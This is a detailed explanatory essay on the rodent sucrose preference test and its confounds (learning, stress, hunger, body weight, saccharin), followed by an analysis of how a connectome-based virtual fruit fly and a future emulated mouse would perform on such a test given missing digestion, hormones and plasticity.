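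Verharen and colleagues therefore recommend long tests without swapping the bottles. This conflicts with the advice of Berrio and colleagues, who count not swapping them as a possible source of side bias. Only 16% of the rat studies they assessed clearly reported swapping the bottles during the test. A laboratory testing a group of animals can address both concerns by leaving the bottles in place and putting the sugar on the left for half the group, but a laboratory testing a single animal has to choose which problem to accept.

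An experiment on the medial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in learning about rewards, shows how a learning problem can look like anhedonia. Verharen and colleagues gave neurons there a light-sensitive protein so that light would silence them. Five thirsty mice then took a one-hour test three times, once with the light off, once with it on for the first 20 minutes, and once with it on for the middle 20 minutes. Their sucrose preference fell only when the light was on at the start. The light had no effect on six control mice without the protein.

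If silencing the neurons had made sugar less valuable, preference should have fallen whenever the light was on. If it had stopped the mice from learning, preference should have fallen only at the start, before they knew which bottle held the sugar. The researchers confirmed both predictions in simulations, and the mice matched the second. With only five animals, the experiment could have missed a small loss of value in the middle period. Still, anyone who ran only the session with the light on at the start would probably have reported anhedonia. An emulated mouse whose synapses changed too slowly could produce the same misleading result.

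### Only chronically stressed males valued sucrose less

Verharen and colleagues next applied the model to two common ways of stressing mice. One was four weeks of mild stress, including cage shaking, crowding, wet bedding, flashing lights and bobcat urine. The other was four hours of confinement in a small tube just before the test. Each mouse then took a 12-hour test with no swaps.

| Stress | Sex | Sucrose preference | ρ | Likely explanation |
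|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks, mild | Male | Lower | Lower | Sucrose was worth less to them |
| Four weeks, mild | Female | Lower | Unchanged | They drank less, so they learned less |
| Four hours, restraint | Male | Unchanged | Higher | Slower learning hid the rise in ρ |
| Four hours, restraint | Female | Lower | Unchanged | Mainly a change in how they drank water |

The results for the chronically stressed males fit the standard interpretation of the test. They chose sucrose less often, their sucrose bouts shrank relative to their water bouts, and their ρ fell. The females' preference also fell, but none of their model parameters changed. The females made fewer licks in total, so the researchers suggest that they had too little experience of the bottles to develop a full preference.

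This explanation for the females is plausible but indirect. The researchers used a one-sided test for sucrose preference, because they expected stress to lower it, and two-sided tests for the model parameters. A fall in preference could therefore reach statistical significance more easily than a fall in ρ, and the researchers may have missed a modest loss of value in the females.

More surprisingly, the restrained males' preference looked normal, but the model indicated that they valued sucrose more and learned more slowly. Someone who saw only the final score would have missed these changes and concluded that four hours of restraint had no effect.

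In both sexes, the effect of chronic stress appeared only in the second half of the test, so a test of less than six hours would have missed it. According to Berrio and colleagues, the traditional test lasts only one hour.

### Food in the cage lowers the value of sugar

The mice in the main experiments went without food for 12 hours, mostly at night, when mice are active. In a further experiment, Verharen and colleagues left ordinary chow in the chamber. The mice licked less overall and their sucrose preference fell. In the model, a lower ρ accounted for this, with no change in learning. The researchers concluded that the high preference scores in their main experiments came at least partly from a need for calories.

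These mice had not been through any stress procedure, so a fall in ρ is not a specific sign of low mood. Verharen and colleagues attribute the rise in preference over the 12-hour session to learning, but mice without food also get hungrier overnight, and the model treats ρ as fixed for the whole session. Some of the apparent learning could therefore be due to growing hunger.

An emulated mouse with no metabolism would have no natural level of hunger. Unless its builders updated its hunger signals, its score would depend on how hungry the original mouse was when its brain was copied. A copy of a well-fed mouse might behave like a mouse with chow always available, and score lower than the living mice in the main experiment. A copy of a hungry mouse might stay hungry however much it drank.

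### How much energy is at stake

A mouse gets few calories from the sugar bottle. It drinks about 5 millilitres of 1% sucrose a day, which contain 50 milligrams of sugar, or 0.2 kcal. An adult mouse eats very roughly 10 kcal of chow a day, so the sugar supplies about 2% of its energy. A mouse might make about 450 drinking bouts in 12 hours, which would average about a tenth of a milligram of sugar per bout.

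So little energy probably isn't much of a reward in itself. The gut could still signal the arrival of glucose regardless of its energy, but with 1–2% sucrose this signal seems to add little to the preference score. T1R3 knockout mice were indifferent to sucrose at that concentration, and the vagotomised mice of Siopi and colleagues showed no clear loss of preference for it.

Chow probably matters because hunger makes sweetness itself more attractive. Markov discusses what the physiologist Michel Cabanac called alliesthesia, the idea that how pleasant a stimulus is depends on how useful it is to the body at the time. In the studies Markov cites, food-deprived animals preferred weaker sucrose solutions than usual and showed stronger signs of enjoyment when they drank sucrose. A hungry mouse may therefore find a 1% solution very attractive even though it provides little energy.

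If this is right, metabolism affects an ordinary sucrose preference test mainly through the animal's state before it drinks, and much less through the sugar's effects after swallowing. An emulated mouse might then need a realistic hunger signal but not a detailed simulation of sugar digestion. Repeating the chow experiment with saccharin would be a good check, because if hunger acts on taste, chow should lower the preference for saccharin too.

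### Depriving animals of food and water before the test

Many laboratories deliberately make their animals hungry or thirsty before the test. Among 860 studies of stressed rats that Berrio and colleagues screened, researchers withheld food or water for more than 12 hours in 73.5% and withheld neither in only 12.1%. The practice comes from the one-hour test, in which a rat that has eaten and drunk freely may consume very little. *Deciphering the Metabolome under Stress* (Papageorgiou, Theodoridou and colleagues, 2023) still describes a period of deprivation as part of the normal procedure, and advises matching the treated and control groups for body weight.

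Hunger and thirst distort the test in different ways. Hungry animals may drink sugar for energy, while thirsty animals may drink from whichever bottle they reach first, or even choose the water. Markov cites work in which water-deprived animals began to prefer sucrose only at a higher concentration, and took longer to develop the preference.

Deprivation also seems to exaggerate the effect of stress. To compare experiments that used different scales, Berrio and colleagues measured the difference between stressed and unstressed rats in standard deviations. Each additional hour of deprivation was associated with a difference 0.03 larger, so five hours corresponded to slightly more than an extra week of stress (0.15 against 0.13). This is a correlation between experiments, and laboratories that deprive their animals for longer may differ in other ways. Length of deprivation also explained only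 about 3% of the variation in results.

It is also not obvious why hunger should widen the gap between stressed and unstressed rats, since laboratories normally deprive both groups of food before the test. Hunger may increase sucrose drinking more in unstressed rats than in stressed ones. Alternatively, stressed rats, which are often already underweight, may react differently to going without food.

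### The dispute over body weight

Chronic stress often makes rats lose weight or grow more slowly, and smaller rats drink less. In the 1990s a group in Aberdeen argued that lower body weight explained the whole effect of stress on sucrose drinking. Matthews and colleagues reported in *Sucrose consumption as an hedonic measure following chronic unpredictable mild stress* (1995) that stressed rats drank less of a 0.9% sucrose solution than controls after three weeks. The difference disappeared once the researchers corrected for body weight. Stressed rats also drank about as much as younger, unstressed rats of the same weight.

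To isolate the cause, the group then compared four sets of rats in *Chronic mild stress and sucrose consumption* (Forbes and colleagues, 1996): rats on the full six-week stress programme, rats that had only its periods without food, rats that had everything except those periods, and rats left alone. Sucrose drinking and body weight fell only in the two sets that went without food. The researchers concluded that food deprivation was necessary and sufficient for the effect, and that sucrose consumption was not a valid measure of an animal's response to reward.

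Willner (1997) replied in *Validity, reliability and utility of the chronic mild stress model of depression* that the Aberdeen rats had lost more than 20% of their body weight, compared with 0–10% in eight other laboratories, because they had gone without food and water for longer. In other laboratories, stressed rats drank less sucrose even per gram of body weight. Several laboratories had found this reduction without using food or water deprivation as a stressor. Rats that lost 20% of their weight on regular daily meals, with no other stress, drank a normal amount of sucrose. Antidepressants restored sucrose drinking without restoring weight.

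Willner also objected to correcting sucrose intake for body weight. He cited studies in which depressed patients scored 6% and 16% lower than usual on a scale of pleasure, and others in which patients who lost weight while depressed lost an average of about 7% of their body weight. Dividing pleasure scores by body weight could make such patients look normal, even though they would still be anhedonic. The correction makes sense only if weight loss causes the fall in sucrose drinking.

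Two later experiments support Willner on timing. In *Stress Modifies the Expression of Glucocorticoid-Responsive Genes by Acting at Epigenetic Levels*, stressed rats drank 50% less sucrose than controls after three weeks, but an 8% difference in weight appeared only by the seventh week. In *Effects of venlafaxine on the expression level and methylation status of genes*, two weeks of stress reduced sucrose drinking by about 40% but had no significant effect on weight. Both experiments measured how much sucrose the rats drank, not its share of their total fluid intake.

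Being small should lower a rat's intake but not its preference score. The Aberdeen group found no change in preference, so their rats were not anhedonic by the usual measure. But Berrio and colleagues found that stress had a larger effect in experiments that reported preference than in those that reported intake. We would expect the opposite if stressed rats drank less sugar only because they were small.

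Hunger from weight loss is also unlikely to cause a low preference. In Verharen and colleagues' experiment, mice without food valued sugar more than mice with chow. Underweight, hungry animals should therefore prefer sugar more strongly, and weight loss would tend to hide anhedonia. Consistent with this, Willner mentions that in some circumstances the rats that lost the most weight had the smallest fall in sucrose drinking.

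Willner's side has the stronger argument about body weight alone, but he overstated the case when he later said that other studies had "comprehensively refuted" the criticism. Berrio and colleagues found a smaller effect of stress in experiments that corrected sucrose intake for body weight than in those that reported preference. The difference disappeared when they looked only at the five experiments that reported both measures for the same rats, so the question is still open.

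### Saccharin and the size of the stress effect

Saccharin rules out calories as an explanation more cleanly, but later results with it have been less clear than Katz's. Harris, Zhou and colleagues (1997), in *Failure to Change Exploration or Saccharin Preference In Rats*, stressed rats for six weeks. The rats ate less and gained less weight than controls, but their preference for saccharin did not change. In a second experiment, three weeks of stress lowered saccharin preference when the rats had gone 24 hours without water, but not when they had gone five. The researchers concluded that the effect depended on dehydration and was not anhedonia.

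Markov cites a study in which stressed rats drank less saccharin only if the stress programme included food deprivation, and another in which stress reduced intake of 1% sucrose but not 0.1% saccharin. Berrio and colleagues found a similar pattern across experiments with little or no deprivation before the test. Stress reduced intake of both sweeteners, but the effect was less than half as large with saccharin as with sucrose.

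One explanation is that part of the stress effect involves calories or the gut's response to sugar, neither of which would play a role with saccharin. This would fit the hint that repeated restraint weakens the vagus nerve's response to glucose. But Berrio and colleagues point out that nearly all the saccharin experiments used the same 0.1% concentration, which rats may like so much that stress has little effect on their preference. They also had only 14 saccharin experiments, compared with 160 for sucrose.

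Willner's 1997 review, however, reports that stress reduced rats' drinking of weak sucrose solutions but not of concentrated ones, which he took as evidence that calories were unimportant. This result is hard to interpret because, at high concentrations, the amount a rat drinks is a poor guide to how much it likes the solution. Rats drink less of very strong solutions even though they still prefer them in a choice test.

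Overall, stress seems to reduce the drinking of sweet solutions. Across 171 experiments, Berrio and colleagues found a large average reduction of 1.44 standard deviations. The true effect is probably smaller. Less precise experiments tended to report larger effects, as one would expect if unsuccessful ones had gone unpublished, and only 5% of the studies they checked for reporting quality mentioned blinding, which keeps researchers from knowing which animals had been stressed. Markov describes a survey in which Willner contacted 170 laboratories that used the procedure. Of the 71 that replied, 75% found it reliable, 21% had difficulty reproducing its effects and 4% could not reproduce them at all.

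The results also varied widely between experiments. Markov cites reports of mice that drank more sucrose solution after chronic stress than unstressed mice did, and of batches of animals in which some individuals drank less, some drank the same amount and some drank more. A normal or high score in a single emulated mouse would therefore be weak evidence that it was not under stress.

### Depressed people usually still like sweet tastes

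Most depressed people seem to keep their liking for sugar, which makes the link between sucrose preference and depression less convincing. In the studies that Markov reviews, depressed patients had a normal preference for sucrose solutions, and people's depressive symptoms did not predict their responses to sweet tastes. At high concentrations, patients tended to rate sucrose as less intense but more pleasant than healthy people did. Patients with Parkinson's disease, many of whom are anhedonic, found sucrose as pleasant as other people did.

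Willner accepts that most depressed patients don't find sweet tastes less pleasant, though some do, and offers two reasons why rodents might differ. Depressed people do seem to get less pleasure from smells, and smell probably contributes more to a rodent's experience of a sugar solution than to a person's. A session with sugar water is also a bigger event for a caged rat than a taste test is for a human volunteer.

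The human and animal tests may also measure different things. A person can rate a sip of sugar water in seconds, while a mouse has hours to learn about the bottles, get hungry and respond to the sugar it has swallowed. A stressed mouse could enjoy each sip as much as ever and still score low because of differences in learning, hunger or its response to swallowed sugar. According to Markov, brain research on anhedonia in people has concentrated on wanting rewards, whereas animal researchers usually interpret sucrose drinking as a measure of liking them.

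Tests of effort can separate the two. Markov cites an experiment in which stressed animals drank less sucrose but worked as hard as usual for a reward when the effort required kept increasing. Onimus and colleagues' vagotomised mice showed the reverse pattern, choosing normally but working less for food. The two experiments used different animals and procedures, so the contrast may not hold up. If it does, an emulated mouse that readily chose the sugar bottle but would not work for sugar would resemble a mouse without vagal input more than a stressed one.

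## A simulated fly that tastes sugar but does not digest it

Nobody can yet give an emulated mouse the sucrose preference test, but a simulated fruit fly is close enough to an emulated animal that it is worth imagining how it would do. In March 2026 a San Francisco start-up released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean itself and starts to eat. The food activates taste neurons in a model of a real fly's brain, but the virtual fly has no gut, so it can't learn which of two equally sweet sugars is nourishing, as living flies can. Its preference score would depend mostly on numbers that its builders chose.

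### From sugar neurons to a feeding movement

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues built the brain model before the virtual fly existed, and described it in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). They based it on the fruit fly connectome, a map of the brain's neurons and synapses traced from electron microscope images. Their version has 127,400 neurons, and the virtual fly's has about 140,000.

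Each is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, one of the simplest kinds of model cell. Its voltage, v, rests at −52 mV, moves up or down with incoming signals, and leaks back to rest when they stop. If v reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. With g standing for the input from other neurons, the rules are:

dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) ÷ 20 ms

dg/dt = −g ÷ 5 ms

Each time an upstream neuron fires, the input g rises by 0.275 mV for each synapse between the two cells if the upstream neuron is excitatory, or falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. If an excitatory neuron with 100 synapses onto another fires once, g jumps by 27.5 mV but fades so quickly that the receiving neuron's voltage rises by only about 4.3 mV, less than the 7 mV it needs to fire. Two such neurons firing together raise the voltage enough to make the receiving neuron fire.

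The researchers took every parameter except the strength of a synapse from earlier work or from the connectome. They set that strength so that the motor neuron MN9 fired at roughly 80% of its maximum rate when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second. MN9 lifts the base of the proboscis, the fly's tube-like mouthpart. *Motor control of Drosophila feeding behavior* describes this as the first step in extending the proboscis to feed.

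The researchers tuned the model so that sugar activates MN9, but the tuning alone can't explain the response. The sugar neurons activated MN9 in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 with randomly shuffled connection strengths. The model also made good predictions about neurons it had not been tuned on. It predicted that 11 of 106 neuron types in the brain's feeding region would activate MN9. When the researchers switched on each type with light in living flies, 10 of those 11 made flies lift the proboscis, compared with 4 of the other 95.

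Water also activates MN9. At input strengths that made MN9 fire 40 times a second, sugar activated 377 neurons in the model and water activated 391, with 250 in common. In living flies, hunger adjusts the sugar-sensing neurons and thirst adjusts the water-sensing ones, which affects what the fly drinks. The model includes neither hunger nor thirst. It also leaves out neuropeptides, the small signalling proteins that often carry such information, and treats dopamine-releasing neurons as ordinary excitatory cells.

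### Connecting the brain to a body

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the start-up connected this brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body. NeuroMechFly has 87 joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly, and it moves inside a physics engine that calculates forces and contacts. The company also added a model of the fly's visual system, but says the model's activity is "somewhat decorative" and has little influence on the fly's behavior.

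The brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. When a leg or the proboscis touches virtual food, the program makes sugar-sensing neurons in the brain model fire. The brain model then calculates its response, and the program reads a small set of output neurons. One of them, oDN1, sets the walking speed, two others steer, and MN9 triggers feeding. Separate controllers, trained to imitate the walking of real flies, turn the walking and steering signals into leg movements. These movements change what the body touches, and the cycle repeats.

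Eon Systems chose many of the links between brain and body by hand, including how fast a stimulus makes sensory neurons fire and how sharply an output neuron turns the fly. The company calls these choices "somewhat arbitrary" and says that 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours.

It also says that internal state, plasticity, learning and hormonal changes are largely missing. Plasticity means lasting changes in the connections between neurons, which animals need for most kinds of learning. A living fly may ignore a taste it would have pursued when hungry, or avoid one it has learned to associate with something bad. None of the components the company combined simulates digestion or blood sugar, so when the virtual fly "eats", it moves its mouthparts but nothing changes inside its body.

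### The dispute over "uploading"

The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced on social media that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that much of the behavior comes from the body, whose controllers already contain the routines for walking and grooming. The brain model only has to trigger them, and even badly timed signals can produce a convincing step. The foundation, which is developing tests for brain emulations, also criticizes the brain model for ignoring metabolic and chemical processes. It argues that an emulation should reproduce the activity inside a living fly's brain, not just reach the food.

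Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* similarly argues that the video would look much the same if a short script replaced the connectome and made the body groom when dusty, feed when it touched sugar and otherwise walk forward. Andregg has replied that there are different levels of uploading. Preserving Hope answers that the brain model of Shiu and colleagues would then already have been a partial upload before anyone gave it a body, and "upload" would lose its meaning.

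A later experiment supports the critics' general point. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) attached the connectome of a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons and no legs, to a simulated fly body. They fed signals from the body's 148 sensors into the worm's sensory neurons at random, then trained an artificial neural network to convert the worm's motor neuron activity into leg movements. The result walked like a fly, although they consider it biologically meaningless.

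The researchers say a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain, but they did not test this, and one of the paper's reviewers asked them to. Another reviewer suggested that the network might have used rhythms that the worm's circuits naturally produce, in which case the model would not be entirely meaningless. The comparison with the virtual fly is also imperfect, because Eon Systems set its links between brain and body by hand, while Brunton and colleagues trained theirs until the walking looked right. Still, the experiment shows that realistic walking reveals little about the brain behind it.

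The evidence is better for feeding than for walking. MN9 is a real motor neuron, and the shuffling experiment suggests that its response to sugar depends on the fly's actual wiring, so the virtual fly might count as a partial emulation of one reflex. Eon Systems says that its results do not prove that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does, and calls the fly a platform for research and demonstration. But a preference test could not distinguish even this reflex from the script that Preserving Hope imagines, because both would make the fly feed when it touched sugar.

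### How living flies learn which sugar nourishes them

In 2011 Dus and colleagues reported a fly version of the Duke experiment on sweet-blind mice. According to Diep's *Sensing Calories Without Taste*, flies engineered not to taste sugar at first showed no preference between sugar water and plain water, but began to choose the sugar water after 15 hours without food. *Neural basis of hunger-driven behaviour in Drosophila* reports that the preference seemed to vary with the level of sugar in the flies' haemolymph, the insect equivalent of blood. A drug that lowered this level strengthened the preference.

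The pox-neuro mutants that Dus and colleagues also used have no taste bristles on their legs or mouthparts, but they could probably still taste sugar. LeDue, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Pharyngeal sense organs drive robust sugar consumption in Drosophila*, found that these mutants have working sweet-taste neurons in the pharynx, or throat. The researchers starved groups of ten flies for 24 hours, then left them in the dark for two hours with dots of plain and sugared agar jelly in different colours. The colour of each fly's belly afterwards showed what it had eaten.

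The mutants strongly preferred arabinose and L-fucose, two sweet sugars that give flies no energy, so nutrition could not explain the choice. Silencing the throat neurons eliminated this preference and most of the preference for sucrose, fructose and glucose. Chen, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Using Pox-Neuro (Poxn) Mutants in Drosophila Gustation Research*, therefore call for re-examining earlier findings that treated the mutants as taste-blind. The other flies in the 2011 study, which lacked two sugar receptors, may also have tasted something, because LeDue and colleagues found several other sweet receptors in the throat.

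However, two hours may be too short for flies to learn much from swallowed sugar. LeDue and colleagues note that in their earlier work, the effect of calories on food choice grew over 16 hours. Mice are also slow to learn to prefer sugar to sweetener.

Experiments on flies with normal taste avoid the problem of incomplete taste-blindness. They often compare ordinary D-glucose with its mirror image, L-glucose, which flies can taste but not use for energy. In *A quantitative feeding assay in adult Drosophila reveals rapid modulation*, starved flies extended the proboscis about equally readily to both. But in a single meal after 36 hours without food, flies drank an average of 0.27 microlitres of D-glucose and 0.17 of L-glucose, so something other than the initial appeal of the taste must have made them drink more D-glucose.

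Hunger can make flies choose the less sweet of two sugar solutions. *Drosophila TRPγ is required in neuroendocrine cells for post-ingestive food selection* reports a choice between 200 mM L-glucose and 50 mM D-glucose. After 5 hours without food, flies chose the sweeter L-glucose. After 18 hours, when their blood sugar would have fallen considerably, they chose the D-glucose, which could nourish them.

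One internal sensor behind such choices is a group of six brain cells that release the hormone DH44. *A post-ingestive amino acid sensor promotes food consumption in Drosophila* cites evidence that nutritious sugars activate these cells directly. *A Fly's Eye View of Natural and Drug Reward* describes an experiment in which flies first went to the sweetest sugar but began to favour the nutritious one after about five minutes. This change depended on the DH44 cells. Unlike the mouse's SGLT1 sensor in the gut lining, these cells are in the brain, so sugar has to reach them through the haemolymph.

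Flies also remember which food nourished them. If they smell an odour while eating sugar, they can stay attracted to that odour for days, but the memory is weaker if the sugar was sweet but not nutritious, according to *Neural basis of hunger-driven behaviour in Drosophila*. *The Dilemmas of the Gourmet Fly* describes the reverse case, in which flies learned from sorbitol, a sugar alcohol that gives them energy but seems tasteless to them. *Preference of position in the proximity of various sugars* links sweetness to short-term memory and nutrition to long-term memory, with different groups of dopamine neurons carrying the two signals.

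Eating also changes how a fly responds to its next taste of sugar. In *Hugin-AstA circuitry is a novel central energy sensor*, starved flies became less sensitive to sweetness after feeding on ordinary food or sucrose for 15 minutes. Arabinose had a similar effect, so part of the change probably came from repeated tasting rather than energy. *Cholecystokinin-like peptide mediates satiety by inhibiting sugar attraction* describes a hormone that also makes flies less attracted to sugar after they eat. It is related to CCK, the gut hormone in the mouse experiments.

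### A sucrose preference test for the virtual fly

An observer could place the virtual fly between a drop of plain water and a drop of 1% sucrose. The fly swallows nothing, so the observer would have to score its preference by the share of feeding time it spends at the sugar.

The builders must first decide how plain water affects the fly's taste neurons. Eon Systems describes inputs for sugar and bitter tastes but not for water. If water activates no taste neurons, the fly never feeds from it and scores 100%. If the builders connect water to the water-sensing neurons that Shiu and colleagues identified, the score depends on how fast they make the sugar and water neurons fire. Suppose feeding time is proportional to the firing rate of MN9, and the builders' settings make MN9 fire 60 times a second at the sugar drop and 20 times a second at the water drop. The fly then scores 75%. If they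 increase the water input until MN9 fires equally fast at both drops, the score falls to 50%, with no change to the sugar or the rest of the fly's brain.

A longer test wouldn't help. Unlike a living mouse, the virtual fly would choose in the last hour much as it did in the first, and swapping the drops would make no difference because it has no memory of where the sugar was. A 12-hour test would also take about 150 days to run on one processor thread, at the speed Shiu and colleagues report of about five minutes of computing per simulated second.

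Analysing the fly's choices with the learning model of Verharen and colleagues could introduce a further error. The model starts every preference at zero, so a fly with a steady preference from the beginning would appear to learn extremely fast, with a learning rate close to 1, although it had learned nothing.

The fly also could not become full. Each contact with sugar would produce the same average response in MN9, whether it was the first or the thousandth. A programmer could make the fly stop feeding after a set time, but the length of its meals would then depend on the timer rather than on its appetite.

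The lack of digestion would show most clearly if the water were replaced with an equally sweet sweetener. If D-glucose and L-glucose make the same taste neurons fire at the same rate, the brain model receives identical input from both, and the simulated fly will feed about equally on each throughout the test. If the L-glucose is more concentrated, as in the experiment with 200 mM L-glucose and 50 mM D-glucose, the fly will favour it. A living fly does the same after 5 hours without food, but the simulated fly would still favour L-glucose after 18 hours or longer.

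An engineer might try to give the fly post-ingestive reward through its DH44 cells, which a complete map of the fly's brain should include. At present these cells have no simulated blood sugar to detect. The engineer could make them fire whenever the fly ate D-glucose, but they work by releasing a hormone, and the brain model simulates only signals across synapses. Even with the hormone added, the fly could not remember which drop had nourished it unless its synapses could change.

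The test would measure neither the fly's mood nor its nutrition. Suppose someone shook the virtual arena every day for four simulated weeks, then compared this fly with an identical, unstressed copy. Stress could not change the fly's synaptic strengths, which are fixed, or its hormone levels, because it has no hormones. Its neurons would return to rest within a fraction of a second after each shake, unless loops in the network kept them active. The two flies would almost certainly get the same average score. If they did not, the most likely explanation would be a difference in the setup of the two simulations.

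## What an emulated mouse would need: taste, digestion, metabolism and nerve signals

Eon Systems calls its virtual fly "very much a work-in-progress", but it wants to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Nobody appears to have specified the gut that such a mouse would need. For an ordinary sucrose preference test, the gut could probably be quite simple. The mouse would need a realistic tongue, a nerve signal that depends on how much sugar reaches the intestine, a hunger level that changes over time, and synapses that can learn. A test of its mood would need more, because an animal's mood depends partly on its body.

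### How far mouse brain models have come

Dueweke (2025), writing for the Allen Institute, describes one of the largest and most detailed simulations of an animal's brain, a model of the whole mouse cortex with almost 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions. It runs on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku and tracks ion flows through many compartments of each neuron. The published animation shows the cortex at rest.

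Signals from a simulated gut would have nowhere to enter this model, because the brainstem, the hypothalamus and the midbrain's dopamine neurons all lie outside the cortex. Even a much bigger model could leave these regions out. Zanichelli and colleagues give the mouse about 52 million neurons in the cerebellum, 8.6 million in the neocortex and 7.2 million in the olfactory bulb. Together these are about 68 million of the brain's roughly 70 million neurons, so a model of these three parts alone would meet their 90% threshold for a "whole brain". *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a shorter web version of the report, sets a stricter threshold of 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The volume condition should rule out a model with no brainstem, but not one that lacks only the tiny cNST.

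The main obstacle is a lack of data, since nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain. Current projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of it. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that correcting the automatic tracing of a whole mouse brain could cost $1 billion or more, though this figure may soon be out of date because an AI system called PATHFINDER has made the work 84 times faster. Computing power is less of a problem. The Fugaku supercomputer can perform more than 400 quadrillion operations per second, while the estimate for a mouse brain is 5–10 quadrillion in the web version of their report and much lower in the full report.

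The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) suggested in May that a working copy of a small animal's brain might be possible within several years. The web version's minimum requirements for an emulation are nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of their synapses, a variety of cell types, and at least simple model neurons that operate on the timescale of real spikes. They do not include plasticity, hormones or a body, so an emulated mouse could meet them all and still be unable to take the sucrose preference test properly, because it might never learn which bottle held the sugar.

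Researchers who build simulated bodies have concentrated on movement. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) reviews models that connect a simulated nervous system to a body with joints, mass and contact forces. Its rodent examples are a mouse with muscles and a rat that imitates the movements of real rats. The only digestive organ in its table of reviewed work is a human oesophagus. In The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar*, neuroscientists who work on such models describe most published ones as "essentially, skeletons of the body" and ask how urgent it is to connect a model of the bladder to a model of the striatum. That connection may not be urgent for research on walking, but a sucrose preference test probably needs a simulated stomach more than realistic legs.

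Zanichelli and colleagues say that builders must encode hormones and neuropeptides, among other inputs. But the embodiment tools they name, such as OpenSim and MuJoCo, simulate muscles, skeletons and physical contact. There is also little data on chemical signals inside the brain. Studies have found 500–850 peptides in the mouse brain, but researchers can monitor only a few in living animals, including orexins and oxytocin.

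### The signals and where they enter the brain

Experiments on living animals suggest seven requirements. Six are signals from the body, and the seventh is the brain's ability to learn from them.

| Requirement | Source | Entry point in the brain | Timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | Taste cells, mainly on the tongue | Nucleus of the solitary tract | Under a second |
| Stomach stretch | Nerve endings in the stomach wall | cNST, through the vagus | Seconds to minutes |
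| Glucose in the intestine | SGLT1 and sensor cells in the gut lining | Mainly the cNST, through the vagus | 3–6 seconds after glucose arrives |
| Glucose in the portal vein and blood | Absorbed sugar and the liver's stores | Nerves from the portal vein; glucose-sensing cells in the brain | Minutes |
| Insulin, ghrelin and leptin | Pancreas, stomach and body fat | Arcuate nucleus of the hypothalamus; VTA | Minutes for insulin, days for leptin |
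| Baseline vagal activity | Organs of the chest and abdomen | Mainly the cNST | Continuous |
| Synaptic plasticity | The brain itself | Circuits that link taste, place and reward | One drinking bout to a day or more |

Taste matters most at the 1–2% sucrose concentrations used in an ordinary test, where T1R3 knockout mice show no preference. It may also be the easiest signal to supply, because modellers already replace sense organs with calculated inputs. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2020 model of the mouse visual cortex in which a set of filters, rather than a simulated eye, converts any film into the spikes that the thalamus would send to the cortex. A similar module could convert a sucrose concentration into spikes in the taste nerve. It would also need a realistic response to plain water, or the preference score would depend on an arbitrary choice by the builders, as it does in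 the virtual fly.

Stomach stretch helps to stop a mouse from drinking, but it doesn't indicate which bottle held the sugar. An emulated mouse without this signal might drink far too much from both bottles, and its preference score might not show the excess.

The signal from the intestine needs separate channels for sugar and sweetener. Its strength is harder to specify, because the vagal recordings from living mice used much higher glucose concentrations than an ordinary test would produce. Anyone building the emulation would have to estimate the response to 1–2% sucrose.

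Hormones need no wiring in the model. A single number can represent the level of insulin in the blood, and the model can apply it to every neuron with an insulin receptor. But it is hard to know which neurons have one, because the electron microscope images behind most wiring diagrams show little about a neuron's receptors. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that an ordinary microscope can show finer detail, can also label proteins, but so far only about 20 in the same sample.

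*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) summarises where the main hunger hormones act. The arcuate nucleus, part of the hypothalamus, responds to leptin, insulin and ghrelin, whose levels reflect body fat, carbohydrate supply and hunger respectively. Dopamine neurons in the VTA also have receptors for all three. Leptin and insulin reduce their activity and make animals eat less, while ghrelin does the opposite. Orexin neurons in the lateral hypothalamus also respond to the body's energy state, and they excite the dopamine neurons.

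Some of these signals also depend on commands from the brain. Animals release insulin before a meal begins, for example, so a realistic pancreas would need input from the emulated brain as well as from the simulated blood.

Setting activity in all the vagal fibres to zero could reduce the baseline firing of the emulated mouse's dopamine neurons. In vagotomised mice, dopamine neurons in the VTA fire less often even without food or drugs. The Blue Brain Project, which modelled part of the rat cortex, replaced inputs from the regions it left out with random input, adjusted to produce realistic background activity. The same method could work for the vagus, though random input would not contain any information about the body.

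Plasticity may be the hardest requirement. *CerebroSim* (2026), a simulation on the scale of the human brain, leaves it out on the grounds that the biological evidence is too weak to set its parameters across a whole brain. Adding a standard learning rule might not be enough. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens if the neuron before it fires up to tens of milliseconds before the neuron after it. The gut's response to sugar comes at least several seconds after the taste, a delay about a hundred times too long. The model would need some way to keep recently active synapses ready to change until the gut signal arrived.

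### From a swallow to a nerve signal

Water and dilute drinks leave the stomach roughly exponentially, which means that a constant fraction of what remains leaves each minute. Suppose G is the amount of glucose in the stomach, still bound to fructose as sucrose, and k is the fraction that leaves each minute. Then:

dG/dt = glucose swallowed per minute − k × G

Glucose enters the intestine at a rate of k × G. Nutrients in the intestine slow stomach emptying, so concentrated sugar leaves the stomach more slowly. A model for the Duke experiment's 27% sucrose would therefore need k to fall as sugar reached the intestine. For 1% sucrose, this correction should be small.

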